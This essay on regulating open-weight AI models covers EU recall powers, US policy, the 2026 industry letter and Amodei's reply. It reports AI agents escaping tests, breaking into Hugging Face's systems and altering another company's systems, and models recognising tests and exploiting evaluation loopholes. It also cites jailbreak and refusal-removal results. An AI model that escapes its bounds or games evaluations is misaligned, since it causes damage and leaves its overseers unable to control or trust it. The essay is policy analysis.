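The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because he writes as a representative of model providers. One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

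On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He was answering a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July. In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first but that investigations are possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

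These incidents raise a different legal problem from open weights. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, whereas a company that publishes weights has clearly gone past testing.

The Commission intends to supervise companies that publish weights. When the AI Office expanded by 38 people in the summer, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) named DeepSeek among the companies the office would monitor and reported that Brussels could bar companies that break the rules from the EU market.

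### An order against a widely copied model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a language model under the MIT licence, and people make 500,000 copies in six months. The Commission then finds that the model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen once somebody removes its refusals. It asks the company to withdraw and recall the model, and the company does everything it can to comply.

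| Who has the model | Does the request bind them? | What happens to their copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | It closes its download page and hosted service in the EU |
| A hosting site, such as Hugging Face | No | The site may agree to remove it |
| A hospital in the EU | No, though a recall is aimed at users like this | It works until the hospital stops using it |
| Someone offering a derivative | No, unless they count as a provider themselves | It stays available under its own name |
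| A private person in the EU | No | It goes on working |
| Anyone outside the EU | No | It goes on working |

The order would make the model harder to find and would probably lead many businesses to stop using it. National authorities, which enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems, might also act against companies that had built the model into a product. But they would first have to find out which companies used the model, then bring separate proceedings against each one.

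Copyright notices would not help much either, because the MIT licence, like those on Microsoft's withdrawn models, lets people keep and share the files.

Modified versions of a model are even harder to cover. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, the threshold would be 700,000 processor-hours. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 processor-hours, though on a much smaller model. The Commission adjusts the threshold for models with systemic risk, but someone who only removes refusals would probably still fall far below it, and so would have none of a provider's duties despite having made the model more dangerous.

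Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned both the sale and the use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

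Such a ban on use can apply to copies that a recall could not retrieve, but the authorities still have to discover what people are doing on their own computers. It is also unclear how far the ban covers private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

### The United States: monitor, but do not restrict

The main federal study of open weights is the NTIA's July 2024 report, which President Biden ordered in 2023. It concluded that the government should monitor the risks of models with widely available weights but not restrict the models for now.

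The report's method made restrictions hard to justify. NTIA's *Background* chapter, which sets out the method, counts a risk as marginal only if open models pose more of it than closed models do, and if it exceeds the risk from less capable AI and other technology, such as search engines. The risk must also come from future models and add to the risk from weights already published. NTIA found such risks difficult to assess because most of the research covered models that were already out.

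The third condition is sensible for deciding what to restrict, since a new rule cannot undo an earlier release. But it is a problem for a policy of monitoring first and restricting later. NTIA acknowledges that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model is public. The government could then restrict the next model, but it would be too late to restrict that one.

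President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that by that July, no enforceable federal rules specifically covered developing or deploying open-weight models.

In 2026 the Trump administration started a voluntary safety review of AI models. Few details are public, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of industry lobbying, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy considers the review voluntary "in name only", since companies that refuse could face export controls or other measures.

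MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the testing company let version 1.1, a hosted model, reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the exclusion works as he describes, the government would review version 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but not version 1.2, which Meta could not switch off after release. That is hard to defend on safety grounds, even if there is a good economic case for open weights.

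Soares reports that some US lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model when there is a severe risk. For hosted models, this would mostly formalise what providers can already do. Developers of open-weight models cannot shut down downloaded copies, so the law would have to exempt those copies or in effect ban the release of open weights.

California has gone further than the federal government with SB 53, enacted in September 2025, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The duty continues after release, but reporting an incident does not give the developer any way to correct copies that others have already downloaded.

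### Comparison with a product recall

A carmaker that recalls a car with faulty brakes can find most of the owners through vehicle registers. The owners usually want the free repair, because the fault endangers them. Owners cannot copy a car, so each repair leaves one fewer faulty car on the road. If someone deletes their copy of an open-weight model, a backup may remain, and the developer cannot check.

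Toys and phone chargers are a closer comparison, since the manufacturer often doesn't know who bought them and has to rely on public notices. Many of these products are never returned, but someone who learns that their charger can catch fire has good reason to stop using it. A business that learns its AI agents will pass on passwords to strangers also has good reason to stop using them, so a recall notice could help a lot with that kind of flaw.

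A recall notice may do harm when the risk is deliberate misuse. If a government announces that it is recalling a model because it helps people make pathogens, anyone who wants that help learns which model to look for.

### Moving the duties elsewhere

Because a recall recovers so few copies, some proposals would apply the main legal duty before release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish the weights of advanced models only if they can show that the risks are manageable, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, suggests that government safety institutes set danger thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a model meets a defined standard.

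Weights published legally in one country are available in all of them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged for potentially high risks in areas such as biological weapons. DeepSeek published R1-0528 around the same time, and they write that it scored higher than Opus 4 on a combination of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the risk that worried Anthropic. But if R1-0528 had been equally dangerous, a strict European release rule would not have stopped people in Europe from downloading it.

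MacCarthy proposes testing models and banning those that fail, and enforcing the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. The usual objection, which he quotes from reporter Tony Peng, is that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse imagery even though some people break those laws. He also wants an agreement with China to deal with companies outside American jurisdiction.

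He goes too far when he writes that bad actors would have to use a site like Hugging Face or rent cloud servers. People downloaded LLaMA through a torrent, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor. His plan is more convincing for the largest models, which few people can run without a data centre. It would work best if the test came before publication, when a ban could still keep the weights private.

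A government could also require businesses that use AI models to keep a list of the models in their products, follow recall notices and replace faulty versions. Mondaq already advises companies to map the AI they use, including AI inside other companies' software. These duties would speed up corrections at hospitals and banks, but those are the users most likely to cooperate anyway. They would also take small companies time and money. Under the open-source exemption, the provider of a model without systemic risk does not have to give these businesses documentation about the model's limits, so they may be badly placed to judge the model.

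Others want developers to pay for the damage their models cause. Boursorama reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the AI Act, regret that the EU dropped plans for such liability. Liability would give developers a reason to test more carefully before publishing. With open weights, it is hard to decide who should pay when somebody else has removed the safeguards. If the original developer is liable, it may stop publishing even fairly harmless models, because it cannot control what strangers do with them. If the law excuses the developer whenever someone has altered the model, victims of deliberate misuse would often have nobody to sue except a person they cannot find.

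## Whether iterative correction can work without rollback

A recall recovers few copies, but that would matter less if developers could make AI safer without one. In iterative correction, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", developers aim to do this by learning from each release. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter making a similar case for open weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disputed parts of it. Much of the disagreement is about which failures people can recover from, and how quickly.

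### Four premises

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. Deployment reveals flaws that testing misses.
2. Early failures are small enough to survive.
3. Developers can fix what they find.
4. The fixes reach the systems people are using.

There is good evidence that deployment reveals flaws, including GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests had missed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which has made testing less reliable. Watching models in use is therefore more important, but a dangerous model is also more likely to pass its tests.

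The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), assumes without argument that early failures are survivable. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable only if society can absorb the first such harm. None of the flaws found in LLaMA, WizardLM-2 or DeepSeek-R1 led to a known catastrophe. But those models were much weaker than current ones, so they are poor evidence of how bad a first serious failure would be now.

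The signatories also expect many teams to find and repair vulnerabilities. Developers can retrain a model to refuse more, but removing what it has already learned is much harder. The signatories largely concede that fixes may not reach existing copies, because developers do not control published weights and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

This makes open weights the limiting case for the argument. A provider with one current hosted version can deliver a fix to everybody, and a provider that lets business customers stay on an older version can still deliver it to most of them. Once a developer has published its weights, it can deliver a fix only to people who choose to adopt it.

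### Failures that allow no second try

The opposing claim is that some failures leave no chance to apply the lesson. Dries Buytaert, who founded the widely used open-source website software Drupal, strongly favours open weights but accepts a version of this claim in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He writes that people might have no real control over a model after its release if it made a catastrophe much easier to cause. By a catastrophe he means mass casualties or damage to society on a similar scale, not fraud or a faulty product.

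In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A provider could shut down a hosted model after such an attack, but the virus would continue to spread. Rollback would therefore come too late for a single failure that large, even if the weights had never been released.

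Open weights make more difference when people survive the failure. After a serious attack with a hosted model, the provider can close the attacker's account and change the model so that nobody else can use it the same way. If the attacker used downloaded weights instead, the next attacker can still use the same file.

Some invented numbers show what this implies. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will use a particular published model to cause a disaster. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is

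1 − 0.98^*n*

which is 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty. Now suppose that better defences halve the yearly chance every year, to 1%, then 0.5%, and so on. The total then stays below 4% however long the copies survive. Permanent weights do not have to pose a permanent risk, but since nobody can end the risk by withdrawing the model, a lot depends on how fast the yearly chance falls.

### Correcting the next model

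Developers can learn from one release and improve the next, even if they never repair an old copy. Microsoft withheld the voice encoder from its December 2025 VibeVoice model after people misused the August models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek-R1 had. Many people eventually switch to a newer model because it is more capable, and they get its safeguards too. Competitors can also learn from a public failure.

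But someone who wants to cause harm can choose from every model ever published. Let *d*ᵢ stand for how much dangerous help the *i*-th published model can give after somebody removes its refusals. After *n* releases, the most help available is

max(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

Publishing a safer model at best leaves this number unchanged. New models are usually more capable, so many will raise it even if they refuse more requests.

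New models do not always refuse more. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. CAISI had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, still refused most malicious cyber requests when attacked with public jailbreaks. The tests were different, and Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the results together give no sign that the newer model is safer.

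### More people looking for flaws

The letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where anyone can examine the code and suggest improvements. Outsiders have found flaws quickly, as Cisco's researchers did with R1.

Buytaert's description of how Drupal handles security problems suggests that the comparison between open-source software and open-weight models only partly works. When someone privately reports a vulnerability, Drupal's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. The owners want to upgrade because the vulnerability endangers their own sites. A jailbreak mainly endangers other people, and some users will welcome it. Fixing a jailbreak is also less convenient, since the developer usually has to retrain the model and users have to replace a very large file.

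Outside scrutiny can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious users may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models. Those weaknesses are harder to find through a hosted service because the provider controls and monitors its use. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He may be underestimating how much research depends on open weights. Academics who study tamper resistance need weights they can modify, and few can afford to train a large model.

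Whichever side is right about this, finding flaws faster does not get a fix to people who don't want it.

### Defences outside the model

People can limit what an attacker could achieve with a model even if nobody can change the model itself. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and a hospital with offline backups can recover from ransomware without paying. Bengio and colleagues call such measures societal resilience. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, including altered copies that nobody has catalogued, and they also work against attackers who use no AI.

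Of the available responses, improving defences does the most to reduce the yearly risk from a model that is already public. An old model's weights stay the same while defences improve, so the model should gradually become less useful to an attacker. People can slow this by fine-tuning the old weights or giving the model better tools, but a developer that wants to correct a published model has no better option.

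Bengio and colleagues find little concrete research on how well most such defences work against AI-related threats, and describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Funding is also small compared with investment in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers.

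A developer decides to publish a model, but hospitals, banks and water companies have to pay for the defences. Everyone benefits when one organisation becomes harder to attack, so each has a reason to spend less than it should.

The signatories go further and argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is plausible for software, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, whether to exploit or repair them. It is less plausible for biology, where a study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

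### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

If an equally dangerous model is already public, publishing another adds little risk, so being unable to roll it back matters little. In the notation above, the new release adds *dₙ* minus the highest earlier value, or nothing if an earlier model was at least as dangerous. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with Chinese models.

The weakness of this reasoning is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a government allows any release that increases the total risk by no more than 5%. After fourteen releases that each use the full allowance, the total risk has nearly doubled, though every developer followed the rule. If the models were hosted, the government could order the last few providers to stop offering them, but if the weights were open, it could not withdraw any of the fourteen.

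If the baseline includes hosted models, it should count only what an attacker could actually get from them. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for a web-hosting company, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model from Anthropic. GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing on ability alone, but attackers could get much less from Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it. Fasano and colleagues also report that the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

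Safeguards on hosted models also fail. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) mentions a recent revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

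### Hosted models can leak or be imitated

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers may still be unable to take the model back, because somebody might steal them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model could be more dangerous than one published on purpose, because hosted models are on average more capable and the thief would have no reason to add safeguards.

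Competitors can also imitate a hosted model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Amodei says large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. If Anthropic withdrew a hosted model, that would not affect any model already trained on its answers.

Some hosted models cause harm before anyone can stop them. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the July attack on Hugging Face the most instructive recent event and points out that it did not involve open weights. The models belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them internally. Mishcon de Reya is right that keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in. But OpenAI could stop the agents and change how it ran them, which it could not have done if they had been running on other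 people's computers.

Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, but the differences are large. Theft requires a successful attack on a well-defended company. Distillation takes time, money and a lot of computing power, and produces a similar model rather than a copy. Anyone with enough disk space can download published weights, often within hours.

### The correction window

Hosted models usually reach a new level of ability months before open-weight models do. Those months could serve as a correction window, when defenders prepare for what people will soon be able to download.

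The length of the window depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so a single comparison like this one is weak evidence.

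The window may be longer for cyberattacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on a cyber version of the index in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months.

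Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. The most capable open-weight models often need expensive hardware, so their weights may be public for some months before people can run anything similarly capable at home.

Anthropic deliberately used such a window in 2026. It considered Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. It therefore released the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building exploits.

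Finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. Firefox's developers work in public, so a security fix can appear in the browser's published code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and produced exploits that needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore need to find the flaw before attackers get a capable model, and then deliver the fix before attackers can learn from it.

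| Task | Can defenders do it in four to seven months? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a hosted service's safeguards | Yes | The provider controls the service |
| Find flaws in critical software | Many of them | Defenders using Mythos Preview found over 10,000 |
| Get the fixes to users | Partly | Some users and organisations update slowly |
| Secure the hardware supply chains of AI data centres | No | Bengio and colleagues expect this to take years |
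| Develop and distribute a vaccine for a new virus | Almost certainly not | Amodei expects it to take years even in the best case |

The window exists only while hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors, reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in August that he would not be surprised if Chinese developers reached the frontier by the end of 2026 or 2027. If a company published the weights of the first model with some dangerous ability, defenders would get no advance warning from a hosted model. Developers of hosted models can also waste the window. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers could have started looking for ways around its safeguards on the same day defenders started looking for vulnerabilities.

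### What permanence protects

Users cannot lose access to an open-weight model, because nobody can take it back. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models. Silicon Sands News reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension lasted 18 days. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

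During the suspension, one company switched off two models worldwide, which is technically what a safety regulator would want to be able to do. But the order concerned who could use the models, not a flaw in them. Businesses that had built products on the models had to wait or find a replacement, while a company running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. The department kept the authority to restore the restrictions. Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could cut off future releases but not copies people already had.

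Permanence can also help in an emergency such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. The company investigated with open models after the safeguards on closed ones blocked the work. It needed a model that would do the work, not necessarily one that couldn't be recalled, and a hosted provider could meet that need by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it may not want to depend on a provider whose own model is attacking it.

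Open weights let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Eight months after DeepSeek released R1, CAISI could still test the original version alongside its successor. With a hosted model, this is possible only while the provider keeps the old version available.

The broadest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, calls this the clearest reason for them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. A provider that can correct a model for everyone can also make it worse, raise its price or refuse to serve a particular country. Users who already have the weights of an open model can run it instead.

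These benefits hold even for an imperfect model, and most apply to models far from dangerous. For a model that could help cause mass casualties, being unable to withdraw it would be a much greater problem than an 18-day interruption.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The public dispute began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American models in performance. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes mid-July reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared the industry letter on X the next day.

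Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign the open letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Microsoft had by then tried twice to withdraw its own model weights.

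Anthropic was the best-known company not to sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei replied on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not improve safety, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

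The two sides agree on a good deal. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and accepts that they increase competition and give customers more control. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, while Nvidia sells chips used to run both hosted and open-weight models.

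The signatories and Amodei differ on when to act. The signatories want to avoid "premature restrictions" and base protections on harms that have already occurred. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Amodei's argument is stronger where the first serious harm could be very large or where fixes cannot reach existing copies, while the signatories' argument is stronger for ordinary faults, which people can observe and recover from.

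Amodei acknowledges that his proposal would be difficult to carry out because the tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten China too. He also wants to restrict chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation. These measures could lengthen the correction window if they worked, but they would not affect weights that are already public.

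### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Buytaert would allow publication by default and divide responsibility according to who controls what. Developers would answer for testing and the decision to release, hosting sites for showing where files came from and keeping them intact, companies for what their products let a model do, and users for deliberate misuse. A government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

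1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, rather than move access to another country or distribution channel?

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

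GLM-5.3, released a month later, would probably not have met the conditions for blocking. It was good at finding ways to break into browsers, but nobody had shown that it made it much easier to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. An American or European order also could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing it in China.

The problem with demanding clear evidence, as NTIA acknowledged, is that the evidence may appear only after people have the weights. Buytaert expects developers to test their models before release, and mandatory tests of the kind Amodei proposes could give evidence to a government while the weights are still private.

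It is harder to tell whether blocking a release would help, because another developer may publish a similar model within months. If a government counts only permanent prevention as a meaningful reduction, it will almost never be able to justify blocking a release. But a four-month delay could be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software that attackers would otherwise exploit. The same delay would achieve much less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for, unless governments could get other countries' developers to wait as well.
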